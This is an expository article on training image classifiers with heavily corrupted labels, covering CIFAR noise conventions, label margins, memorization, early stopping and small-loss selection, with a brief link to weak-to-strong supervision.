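# Deep networks trained on extremely noisy labels: what the image benchmarks show and whether it carries over to weak supervisors

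## The benchmarks and what a 90 percent noise rate means

Learning with noisy labels is the area of machine learning concerned with training classifiers on data in which some of the labels are wrong. The usual task is supervised image classification, in which a neural network is given a large set of images, each with a label for what it shows, and training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the labels. Researchers then measure how often the network correctly classifies images that were not in the training set. Correct labels are expensive. People make mistakes when they label images by hand, and labels scraped from shopping sites or search engines are often worse, so researchers want to know how many errors a network can tolerate and how to make it tolerate more.

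Much of this research uses two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which date from a 2009 report by Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (cat, dog, deer, truck and so on) with 5,000 training images each, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with 500 each. *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a baseline for both: an ordinary 18-layer network trained on the correct labels reached a test accuracy of 94.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 73.2 percent on CIFAR-100.

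"Ordinary" training means training with the cross-entropy loss. For each image the network outputs a probability for every class, and the loss on that image is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, write the total as a sum over the training set:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^T \log(h_\theta(x_i))$$

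where $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the list of predicted probabilities for image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is a list with a 1 at the given label and 0 everywhere else. A network that puts probability 0.9 on the label pays about 0.1, one that puts 0.1 on it pays 2.3, and one that puts 0.01 on it pays 4.6. Nothing in the formula separates a right label from a wrong one. If a picture of a dog carries the label "car", the only way to lower the loss on that picture is to raise the probability of "car".

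The CIFAR datasets suit this work because their labels are nearly all correct. The experimenter starts from these clean labels, overwrites a chosen share of the training labels at random, trains a network on the resulting noisy labels, and tests it on images whose labels are unchanged. The network can therefore score far above the accuracy of the labels it learned from.

Real label error rates are lower than the 80 or 90 percent in the headline experiments, which are stress tests. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports error rates of about 9, 18 and 40 percent for three sets of human labels collected for CIFAR-10, and lists an estimate of 38 percent for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs.

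These stress tests bear on a question about supervising AI systems, often called weak-to-strong, which is whether a stronger model (the student) can learn a task from labels given by a weaker model (the supervisor). Suppose the task is yes-or-no, and the supervisor is right only slightly more often than a coin flip, with errors that depend on the input. A network that reaches 90 percent accuracy from mostly wrong labels seems encouraging for this case. How encouraging it is depends on what "mostly wrong" means, and papers use the phrase differently.

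### How labels go wrong

The standard description of label noise is a noise transition matrix. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, define its entries as

$$Q_{ij} = \Pr(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i),$$

the probability that an image whose true class is $i$ ends up with the label $j$. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry in a row gives the share of that class whose labels are still right.

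Symmetric noise replaces a label with one drawn uniformly from the classes, regardless of the image. All the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ are equal, so a dog's label is as likely to change to "truck" as to "cat".

Class-conditional noise, also called asymmetric noise, depends on the true class. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe imitates plausible human confusions by relabeling some deer as horses, some trucks as automobiles and some birds as airplanes, and by swapping some cat and dog labels. Han and colleagues use a more regular version called pair flipping, which gives a fixed share of each class the label of the next class in the list.

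With instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error varies from image to image. Bai and Liu (2021), in *Me-Momentum Supplementary*, write the matrix as a function of the image, $T(x)$, with entries $\Pr(\bar{Y} = j \mid Y = i, X = x)$. A blurred photo of a dog may then be mislabeled "cat" far more often than a sharp one, so no single matrix describes the dataset. Under symmetric or class-conditional noise, every dog image is equally likely to be mislabeled, whatever it looks like.

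The well-known results at 80 and 90 percent are for symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise, papers generally stop at 40 percent because, according to *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), certain classes become theoretically indistinguishable above 50 percent. If more than half the deer are labeled "horse", for example, the labels alone give no reason to think they are deer.

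### Two conventions for one number

The noise rate $r$ is the nominal share of training labels that the experimenter corrupts, and $K$ is the number of classes. Corrupting a label can mean either redrawing it from all $K$ classes or replacing it with a wrong one.

In the inclusive convention the new label comes from all $K$ classes, with the true one among them, so one redraw in $K$ lands back on the correct answer. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) gives the resulting probabilities:

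$$P(\text{true class}) = 1 - r + \frac{r}{K}, \qquad P(\text{each wrong class}) = \frac{r}{K}.$$

In the exclusive convention the new label comes only from the $K-1$ wrong classes, so every corrupted label is an error. Han and colleagues use this form, as does *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023):

$$P(\text{true class}) = 1 - r, \qquad P(\text{each wrong class}) = \frac{r}{K-1}.$$

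Learning depends on the label margin, which is the probability that the noisy label is the true class minus the probability of the most likely wrong class. The margin is $1 - r$ under the inclusive convention and $1 - rK/(K-1)$ under the exclusive one. While it is positive, someone with many independent noisy labels for one image could find the true class by taking the most common label. At zero, chance determines which label is most common. *Rethinking Weak Supervision* notes that theorists usually just assume the true label is the dominant one, which amounts to assuming a positive margin.

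The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 dogs. At 80 percent inclusive noise, the experimenter redraws about 4,000 of their labels at random, and about 400 of those are "dog" again. About 1,400 dogs (28 percent) then have the right label, and about 400 (8 percent) have each of the nine wrong ones. Most dogs are mislabeled, but "dog" is still more than three times as common as any other label. At 90 percent inclusive noise, 950 dogs (19 percent) have the right label and 450 (9 percent) have each wrong one, so "dog" is still about twice as common as any other label.

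At 90 percent exclusive noise, 500 of the 5,000 dog photographs keep the right label, and the other 4,500 are split evenly among the nine wrong classes, 500 to each. Each of the ten labels, including the right one, is then on 10 percent of the dogs, so the labels are no better than ones picked uniformly at random.

| Dataset | Nominal rate and convention | True class | Each wrong class | Label margin |
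|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, inclusive | 28.0% | 8.0% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, exclusive | 20.0% | 8.9% | 11.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 90%, inclusive | 19.0% | 9.0% | 10.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 90%, exclusive | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80%, inclusive | 20.8% | 0.8% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80%, exclusive | 20.0% | 0.8% | 19.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 90%, inclusive | 10.9% | 0.9% | 10.0 points |
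| CIFAR-100 | 90%, exclusive | 10.0% | 0.9% | 9.1 points |

On CIFAR-100 the choice of convention hardly matters, because a redraw from a hundred classes hits the true one only once in a hundred times. The table also shows how spread out the errors are there. At 90 percent inclusive noise the true class is about twelve times as likely as any particular wrong one, against roughly twice as likely on CIFAR-10. (CIFAR-100 remains the harder benchmark: with 500 images to a class, that 10.9 percent comes to some 55 correctly labelled examples.)

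The exclusive margin reaches zero at $r = (K-1)/K$, which is 90 percent for ten classes and 99 percent for a hundred. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) proves that its loss functions tolerate symmetric noise below the same threshold. For two classes the threshold is 50 percent, and *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) accordingly keeps the flip rate $\rho$, the probability that a label is wrong, below one half. Noise at rate $\rho$ multiplies the signal in the labels by $1 - 2\rho$.

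Exclusive labels regain some information when the noise rate rises past the threshold. At 100 percent exclusive noise, the label "dog" guarantees that the picture does not show a dog. *NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers have studied this kind of supervision in its own right, under the name of complementary labels. A higher error rate therefore does not always make a set of labels less informative, and exclusive labels on CIFAR-10 are least informative at 90 percent noise.

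Some papers do take care over the distinction. Kim and colleagues mark their inclusive noise as "symm-inc" and state that nominal rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent on CIFAR-10 leave 9, 27 and 45 percent of the labels actually wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general conversion: if $p$ is the probability of a redraw from all $C$ classes, the share of wrong labels is

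$$\eta = \frac{(C-1)p}{C}.$$

It then calls $\eta$ the noise rate. *Reliable Label Correction* uses $\eta$ for the redraw probability, which is $p$ in this formula, so values of $\eta$ from the two papers can't be compared directly.

### "Extremely noisy" in 2018

Han and colleagues used "extremely noisy labels" in the subtitle of their 2018 paper to mean noise rates of 45 and 50 percent. The 50 percent noise was symmetric and exclusive, so on CIFAR-10 the true class keeps 50 percent of the labels and each wrong class gets 5.6 percent. That margin of 44 points is more than four times the margin at 90 percent inclusive noise. By this measure, the benchmarks became much harder within two years.

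The 45 percent noise was pair flipping, which is a much harder test than the rate suggests. All the errors in a class go to one other class, so the true class leads by only 10 points, 55 percent to 45. In an example with five classes, Han and colleagues compare this 10-point lead with one of 37.5 points under symmetric noise, and conclude that pair flipping is much harder. MentorNet, an earlier method that selects probably clean examples, scored 71.1 percent on CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise and 58.1 under pair flipping. Co-teaching dropped much less, from 74.0 percent to 72.6.

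Arazo and colleagues, on the other hand, cite earlier research suggesting that uniform noise is harder than class-conditional noise. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments also provide evidence for this. Ordinary training reached 85.0 percent at its best epoch under 40 percent class-conditional noise, but only 62.9 percent under 80 percent inclusive symmetric noise. The margin is 20 points in both cases, at least for the classes that the class-conditional recipe corrupts. But that recipe leaves half the classes alone, and even the corrupted classes keep 60 percent of their labels. The margin is therefore an incomplete measure of difficulty, because it determines whether the labels favour the right answer but not how many images or how much care it takes to extract that answer.

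### One method, two scores

The clearest evidence that the convention matters comes from Li and colleagues, who tested one method, DivideMix, under both. DivideMix trains two networks that sort the training set into probably clean and probably mislabelled examples, and gives the probably mislabelled ones pseudo-labels, which come from the networks' own predictions. The main results use inclusive noise, and an appendix repeats the experiment with exclusive noise because some earlier papers had used it.

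At a nominal noise rate of 80 percent, DivideMix scores 93.2 percent on CIFAR-10 with inclusive noise and 79.8 percent with exclusive noise. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding scores are 60.2 and 60.0 percent.

The conversion formula accounts for both pairs. Its inverse multiplies an exclusive rate by $K/(K-1)$ to give the inclusive rate with the same label probabilities. For ten classes, 80 percent exclusive is equivalent to 88.9 percent inclusive, so the second CIFAR-10 experiment had nearly the same noise as one at 90 percent inclusive. Its score of 79.8 percent is slightly above the 76.0 percent that DivideMix scored at 90 percent inclusive noise, as expected from the slightly lower noise rate. For a hundred classes, 80 percent exclusive is equivalent to 80.8 percent inclusive, a difference of less than one point that should have almost no effect on accuracy.

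The main table reports both the best accuracy, from the epoch that scored highest on the clean test labels, and the last accuracy, averaged over the final ten epochs. The appendix gives one figure for each setting and does not label it as best or last. This ambiguity cannot explain a gap of 13.4 points, because the best and last accuracies for DivideMix differ by only 0.3 points at 80 percent inclusive noise on CIFAR-10.

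At low noise rates, the choice between the inclusive and exclusive conventions barely affects the scores. At a nominal 20 percent on CIFAR-10, DivideMix scores 96.1 under one and 96.2 under the other, and it still reaches 94.3 at 60 percent exclusive noise. Accuracy stays almost flat over most of the range, then drops 17 points between 80 and 90 percent inclusive noise. The two conventions differ most at these high rates, where a small change in noise reduces accuracy the most.

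Mixing results from the inclusive and exclusive tables can distort comparisons between methods. On CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80 percent noise, MentorNet has 49.0 percent accuracy in the exclusive table, about 31 points behind DivideMix. Comparing that 49.0 with DivideMix's 93.2 from the inclusive table would increase the gap to 44 points.

### Papers that report the impossible

Several papers describe exclusive noise and report good results on CIFAR-10 at a 90 percent noise rate. If exclusive noise at that rate leaves nothing to learn, these papers need checking. Two of them show what a reader can and cannot work out from the published scores.

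Yi and colleagues write that under symmetric noise each label has the same probability of "flipping to any other classes", which on a plain reading is the exclusive convention. They test CIFAR-10 at noise rates up to 90 percent. Their method trains the network to give similar internal representations to images it judges to be of the same class, and it scores 81.7 percent at 90 percent noise. Ordinary cross-entropy training scores 39.4 percent, which is the more telling result.

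Labels with a zero margin could not give that result. A network might still learn from the pixels that dogs resemble one another, but it could not learn from such labels which group of images to call "dog", so its expected accuracy would be 10 percent. A single run might score higher by luck, particularly when the experimenter reports the best epoch, but luck does not explain why all eight comparison methods averaged between 30 and 51 percent over three runs each.

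The scores at 80 percent noise also suggest that Yi and colleagues used inclusive noise. Their ordinary training scores 59.3 percent, close to the 62.9 percent that Li and colleagues got from the same type of network with inclusive noise. Exclusive noise would probably have given about 45 percent, based on a straight line between Li and colleagues' inclusive scores at 80 and 90 percent. The noise was therefore almost certainly inclusive, and Yi and colleagues described it imprecisely. Their "90 percent" then means that 81 percent of the labels are wrong and that the true class still has about twice the share of any other.

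The other case is less clear. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Decoupled Meta Label Purifier*, say that they replace labels "with one of the other classes uniformly" and strictly follow the protocol of Han and colleagues. That protocol is exclusive, which caused no problem in 2018 because Han and colleagues never used symmetric noise above 50 percent, but Tu and colleagues go up to 90 percent. However, the cross-entropy and DivideMix rows in their main comparison are identical to those in the inclusive table of Li and colleagues, so at least those baselines come from inclusive noise.

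Tu and colleagues' headline score doesn't show which convention they used. Their method corrects the training labels using 1,000 clean images, and its strongest version reaches 94.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise. But it also reaches 91.7 percent at "100 percent" noise, where the paper treats every training label outside the clean set as unreliable. A method that can do without the noisy labels will score well under either convention. The published code doesn't settle the question either, because Tu and colleagues supply the noisy labels as ready-made files and don't explain in the instructions how they made them.

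The supporting experiments contain better clues, though two of the results seem to conflict. At the 90 percent rate, Co-teaching scores 14.6 percent, which is close to guessing and consistent with exclusive noise. In the same table, ELR+, which also works without clean images, scores 75.2 percent, which is too high for exclusive noise. The ELR+ score is stronger evidence because no method can succeed on uninformative labels, while a weak method can fail even on informative ones, provided that the score comes from the same labels and not from an earlier paper.

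An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, avoids that doubt. Tu and colleagues switched off the component that consults the clean images and kept a simple classifier, which learns from the noisy labels using features the network had acquired without any labels. Accuracy was still 67.4 percent at the 90 percent noise rate. If the equations in the paper describe the whole of that variant, it could learn the class names only from the noisy labels, so those labels must have favoured the right ones.

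## Ordinary training: random errors cancel, then the network memorizes them

DivideMix and its rivals all try to improve on ordinary cross-entropy training, which treats every label as correct. Two results from 2017 make it hard to say how much wrong labels harm ordinary training. One group trained a network on handwritten digits with a hundred randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one, and it still reached over 90 percent accuracy. Another group, led by Chiyuan Zhang, showed that standard networks can fit entirely random labels, which have no pattern to learn. If a network can memorize any set of labels, it is odd that the random ones did so little harm in the first experiment.

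### Diluting the correct labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues ran the digit experiment in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept a full set of correctly labeled examples and added α randomly labeled ones for each. This separates the effect of adding noise from the effect of losing correct labels, which most noise experiments combine because they overwrite labels. The random labels came from all the classes, including the correct one, so a dilution of α gives the same label probabilities as an inclusive noise rate of α/(1+α).

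On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still reached 91 percent accuracy with α at 100, where about 11 labels in 101 are right and pure chance would give 10.1. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40 percent. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network reached 85 percent at α = 10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, an 18-layer network reached 70 percent at α = 5, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.

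Real errors are rarely spread evenly over the wrong classes, so Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the random labels towards particular wrong digits, with α fixed at 20. They tried favouring the digits a network most easily confuses with the true one, those it least easily confuses, and digits in random order. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. This is consistent with accuracy depending on the label margin, but in all these tests the errors depended at most on the true class and never on the individual image.

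The harm also depended on which images had the random labels. When the extra examples were CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. Random pixels with random labels did no harm. Wrong labels apparently do the most harm on images that resemble the test images.

### Why the errors cancel

A network trains on batches of examples. For each batch it computes a gradient, the direction in which to change its weights to lower the average loss, and takes a small step that way. Rolnick and colleagues considered an infinitely large batch, in which every label appears exactly as often as its probability. With $K$ classes and $\hat y_k$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, the loss becomes

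$$H_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\langle \log \hat y_{\text{true}} \rangle \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{K(1+\alpha)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \langle \log \hat y_k \rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over images. The first term is the ordinary loss on correct labels, divided by $1+\alpha$. The second treats all classes alike and is lowest when the network gives them equal probabilities, so it discourages confidence without favouring any wrong class.

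Suppose a network at the start of training gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 percent. Cross-entropy pushes each class's score by the label minus the predicted probability. For a correctly labeled dog, the push is +0.9 for "dog" and −0.1 for each other class. At α = 10, the average label on a dog is 18.2 percent "dog" and 9.1 percent each other class, so the average push is +0.082 for "dog" and −0.009 for each other class. These are the correct-label values divided by eleven, so on average the noise shrinks the gradient without changing its direction.

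This is exact only while the predictions are uniform. Later the second term limits the network's confidence, and the loss is lowest when the network assigns "dog" a probability of 18.2 percent. But "dog" is still the top class, and accuracy depends only on the top class.

In a real batch of 128 at α = 10, about 12 examples have a guaranteed correct label, and the random labels on the other 116 cancel only roughly. Larger batches should therefore help, and they did when Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on MNIST. They also trained directly on $H_\alpha$, which simulates an infinitely large batch, and found that accuracy no longer fell as α rose.

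Cancelling takes a lot of data. To reach 90 percent on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 labels in total. This 23-fold growth is close to what a rough statistical argument predicts. Detecting a margin of size $m$ among random votes takes a number of votes proportional to $1/m^2$, and the margin here is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total should grow about 21-fold. By the same rule, if a labeler makes purely random errors, halving its margin roughly quadruples the number of labels a student needs.

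With unlimited data, ordinary training could in principle reach the best possible accuracy at any noise rate that leaves a positive margin. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved this for exclusive symmetric noise at any rate $r$ below $(K-1)/K$. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ truly belongs to class $k$, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that its noisy label is $k$. Then

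$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x) - r/(K-1)}{1 - rK/(K-1)}.$$

The denominator is the label margin. As long as it is positive, $p_k$ rises with $q_k$, so the most probable noisy label is also the most probable true class. A classifier that estimates the noisy probabilities accurately enough will pick the right class without knowing $r$.

The theorem assumes that the classifier is consistent, meaning that the average gap between its estimates and the real $q_k(x)$ shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows without limit. Other mathematicians have proved consistency for certain networks, including some with more parameters than examples, provided that the initialization, step size and number of training steps are right. The theorem does not give the number of examples required. It also assumes that the noise is symmetric. For two classes with unequal flip rates, an older result by Gábor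 Lugosi allows the error to exceed the best possible error, and with rates of 30 and 40 percent his formula allows up to twice the best possible error.

Results for unlimited data can also mislead when inputs have many dimensions. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (El Firdoussi and Seddik, 2026) analysed a linear two-class classifier under class-conditional noise when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. The classifier that is optimal in low dimensions failed badly in this setting.

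### How memorization takes over

A network that has memorized its training set estimates $q_k(x)$ poorly, because it puts nearly all its probability on whichever label an image happened to receive. Ordinary training avoids this for a while because networks usually learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they fit the random labels of individual ones, as Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017.

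Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) traced this order to the gradient in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. At first the network's predictions are all much alike, so every example has about the same weight in the gradient and the random errors cancel. Suppose that, at a modest noise rate, the network then learns to recognize dogs and gives a correctly labeled dog a 95 percent probability of being a dog. That image now has a weight of only 0.05. If another dog is mislabeled "car" and the network gives that label a probability of 1 percent, the image has a weight of 0.99. The wrong labels come to dominate the gradient, and a network with enough parameters can fit them one image at a time.

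Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier separating two round clusters of points also improves at first, even on the mislabeled points, and then memorizes every wrong label. Their proof covers inputs with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. So memorization doesn't require depth, though having many dimensions is part of their explanation.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) trained small networks on MNIST with exclusive noise. At a noise rate of 80 percent, test accuracy peaked at 86.3 percent after about three epochs (passes through the training set). At epoch 5 the network still predicted the true class for 83 percent of the mislabeled training images. By epoch 23 it had memorized half of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 it had memorized 96 percent of them, and test accuracy had fallen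 to 20 percent.

CIFAR shows the same decline. These are Li and colleagues' scores for ordinary cross-entropy training over 300 epochs, with inclusive noise:

| Dataset | Noise rate | Labels that are right | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 55.0% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 28.0% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 16.8% |
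| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 20.8% | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 3.5% |

On CIFAR-10, final test accuracy is within three points of the percentage of labels that are correct. The MNIST networks also finished close to that percentage, with final accuracies of 85.5, 65.9, 43.0 and 20.0 percent when 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the labels were correct. It is as if the memorizing network gave each new dog the label of a randomly chosen training dog. A student trained too long on random errors ends up about as accurate as its labels, or considerably less accurate on CIFAR-100.

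Liu and colleagues tried to hold the network at the early stage by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the average cross-entropy loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term, $p_i$ is the network's current prediction for image $i$, and $t_i$ is a running average of its past predictions for that image. The angle brackets now mean the inner product, and the loss is lower when $p_i$ and $t_i$ agree because their inner product is larger. The new term keeps the gradient from fading on correctly labeled images. It also opposes the gradient from the wrong label on mislabeled images, as long as the network's early predictions for them were right.

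With a 34-layer network at 80 percent symmetric noise, this early-learning regularization raised accuracy from 53.8 to 73.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.1 to 29.8 percent on CIFAR-100. Changing the learning-rate schedule raised the CIFAR-10 score further, to 80.7 percent. The schedule has nothing directly to do with label noise, so this gain is a reason for caution when comparing scores from different training recipes.

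### The same share of correct labels, half the accuracy

On CIFAR-10, dilution at α = 10 and the benchmark at 90 percent inclusive noise give almost the same label probabilities, so they make a useful comparison.

| | Dilution, α = 10 | Benchmark, 90% inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Labels | 550,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with the true class | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Share with each wrong class | 9.1% | 9.0% |
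| Correct labels in total | about 100,000 | about 9,500 |
| Network | 101 layers | 18 layers |
| Test accuracy | 85% | 42.7% best, 16.8% last |

The diluted labels are very slightly worse, but there are eleven times as many of them. In Rolnick and colleagues' terms, the benchmark is a dilution of α = 9 with 5,000 clean examples in place of 50,000. In their MNIST experiments, accuracy collapses when the number of clean examples falls below a threshold that rises with the noise, so one would expect a large gap between the two columns.

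Rolnick and colleagues made their extra examples by reusing the same images, so each CIFAR-10 image appears with eleven labels. A network cannot fit eleven conflicting labels for one image. It can at best match their frequencies, and on average the true class appears twice and each wrong class once. In the benchmark, each image has a single label, usually wrong, which the network can memorize. This does not seem to explain the whole difference, because Rolnick and colleagues also trained on a small part of MNIST with new images as the noisy examples, and the results were essentially identical.

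It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the quantity of data, because the networks and the tuning also differ. Rolnick and colleagues' smaller networks lost accuracy faster than the 101-layer one as noise increased. They also tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, while Li and colleagues used one schedule throughout. Neither group ran the same network with the same settings on both datasets.

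Extra labels from a weak supervisor help only if their errors cancel the earlier ones, and a model that labels the same input again will often repeat its mistake. Dilution may therefore not be the more relevant experiment for weak supervisors, even though a model can label as many inputs as its owner can supply.

### Stopping without clean labels

Picking the best epoch requires clean test labels, so someone with only noisy data can't do it. The training loss is no substitute, because it keeps falling while the network memorizes the errors. On MNIST at 80 percent noise, Baygorrea and Gomes tried stopping when the training loss levelled off, and ended up 65 points below the best epoch.

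Picking the epoch on the test set can also change which method appears to win. Liu and colleagues built ELR+, a stronger version of their method with two networks and other additions, and chose its epoch on a separate validation set. It scored 75.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise, just behind the 76.0 percent DivideMix scored at its best epoch on the test set. At its own best epoch, ELR+ reached 78.7 percent. Accuracy at the last epoch avoids this advantage, but it is a harsh measure of ordinary training because nobody would deliberately continue until the network had memorized everything. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore adds a third figure, the test accuracy at the epoch that does best on noisy validation data.

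Noisy validation can work because random errors cancel there too. If a network's true accuracy is $a$, its expected accuracy against labels with inclusive noise is

$$(1-r)\,a + \frac{r}{K}.$$

A better network still scores higher on noisy validation labels, but the differences are multiplied by $1-r$. At 90 percent noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training's best and last accuracies of 42.7 and 16.8 percent would appear as 13.3 and 10.7 percent. With 5,000 validation labels, the sampling error is about half a point, so the difference is large enough to detect. With 500, the error is about 1.5 points, and the choice becomes unreliable. Baygorrea and Gomes saw this effect on MNIST at 80 percent exclusive noise, where the epoch chosen by noisy validation was 0.8 points less accurate than the best epoch with 5,000 labels and 3.8 points less accurate with 500.

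*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduces Label Wave, a method that decides when to stop training without a validation set. It counts how many training images change predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns patterns that many images share, then rises as the network starts fitting wrong labels and its other predictions become unstable. Label Wave smooths the count and stops training at the first minimum. At 80 percent symmetric noise, it chose a network with 37.1 percent accuracy, compared with 37.5 percent at the best epoch. Label Wave chose the epoch well but the classifier was still poor, so early stopping can avoid the damage from memorization but doesn't teach the network what it hasn't yet learned. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*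 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the Label Wave network only as the starting point for a second stage of training.

In Baygorrea and Gomes's tests at 80 percent noise, one setting of Label Wave lost 1.1 points and another lost 3.0, and the experimenters needed clean labels to find out which was better. They also tested their own rule, which stops training when a combined measure of the uncertainty and unevenness of the predictions peaks. It lost 0.4 points at 40 percent noise and 60 points at 80 percent, so a stopping rule that works at moderate noise may be useless at the rates in the headline experiments.

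All these rules depend on the network learning the shared patterns first, which doesn't always happen. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems fitted the wrong labels before the right ones. So did a three-layer network trained on MNIST when every training step used the whole dataset.

Early stopping may also be unnecessary for some networks. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images plus 1,400 pictures of automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks got worse as they memorized the automobiles, but large, deep ones predicted best after memorizing them all. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesize that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy don't benefit from early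 stopping even under extensive label noise.

Li and colleagues' baselines suggest that this is not a general rule. Their 18-layer network has about 11 million parameters for 50,000 images, a higher ratio than any in the cat-and-dog experiment, but at 50 percent noise it still lost more than 21 points between its best and last epochs. The amount of noise may be the main difference, since only 20 percent of the cat-and-dog labels were random.

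Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's own theory points the same way. They analysed a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Its behaviour depends on a ratio $b$, which compares the part of the kernel that can fit individual labels with the part that learns the shared rule. Early stopping helps whenever $b$ is below a critical value, and for a share $\varepsilon$ of random labels their formulas give

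$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

That is about 1.5 when 20 percent of the labels are random and about 156 when 90 percent are. A kernel that can safely memorize all the labels at 20 percent may well need early stopping at 90 percent.

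## Selecting probably clean examples: co-teaching and its relatives

Early stopping ends training on all examples, including correctly labeled ones that the network could still learn from. Small-loss selection continues training but leaves out examples whose labels look wrong. At each step, the network trains only on the examples whose given labels it currently fits best.

### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

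A network usually learns shared patterns before it memorizes individual labels, so the loss on a wrong label tends to stay high for a while. An example with a low loss is therefore more likely to have the right label. If the network gives a picture of a dog a 40 percent probability for "dog" and 5 percent for "car", the loss is 0.9 with the label "dog" and 3.0 with the label "car".

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, show that even a mislabeled image usually moves towards its true class at first. For a small training step, the change in the network's probability for class $c$ on image $x$ is roughly proportional to an inner product:

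$$f(x;\theta_{t+1})_c - f(x;\theta_t)_c \;\propto\; \langle \nabla_\theta\, \ell(c,x),\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{batch}} \rangle,$$

where $\ell(c,x)$ is the loss the image would have if its label were $c$, and $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the average loss on the batch. Gradients from correctly labeled dogs add up while random errors largely cancel, so a typical step raises the probability of "dog" even for most dogs labeled "car". Pan and colleagues measured this inner product on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40 percent of them wrong. Early in training it was largest for the true class, even on mislabeled images, and only later did the given label overtake it. The argument assumes a positive label margin.

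Selection is a special case of reweighting, which minimizes a weighted loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i \ell_i$ with weights $v_i$ between 0 and 1. In selection, each weight is either 0 or 1, and an example with weight 0 contributes neither its image nor its label to training. Relabeling instead replaces the given label.

### MentorNet and Decoupling

In *MentorNet*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried both fixed and learned rules for weighting training examples. The simplest fixed rule, called self-paced learning, keeps every example whose loss is below a threshold. For the learned version, they trained a second network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with known true labels. It predicts whether a label is correct from the example's loss, the recent trend in losses, the label and the stage of training.

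At a nominal 80 percent noise on CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network scored 18 percent with ordinary training, 33 percent with the best fixed rule and 49 percent with the learned weights. The 49 percent that Li and colleagues list for MentorNet therefore came from a method with access to clean labels. The learned rule also transferred to CIFAR-100, where it scored 35 percent against 14 for the fixed rule, without any true CIFAR-100 labels. (Jiang and colleagues' description of the noise reads as inclusive, but Li and colleagues list it as exclusive. The 18 percent from ordinary training fits exclusive noise better, because a memorizing network tends to end up near the share of correct labels.)

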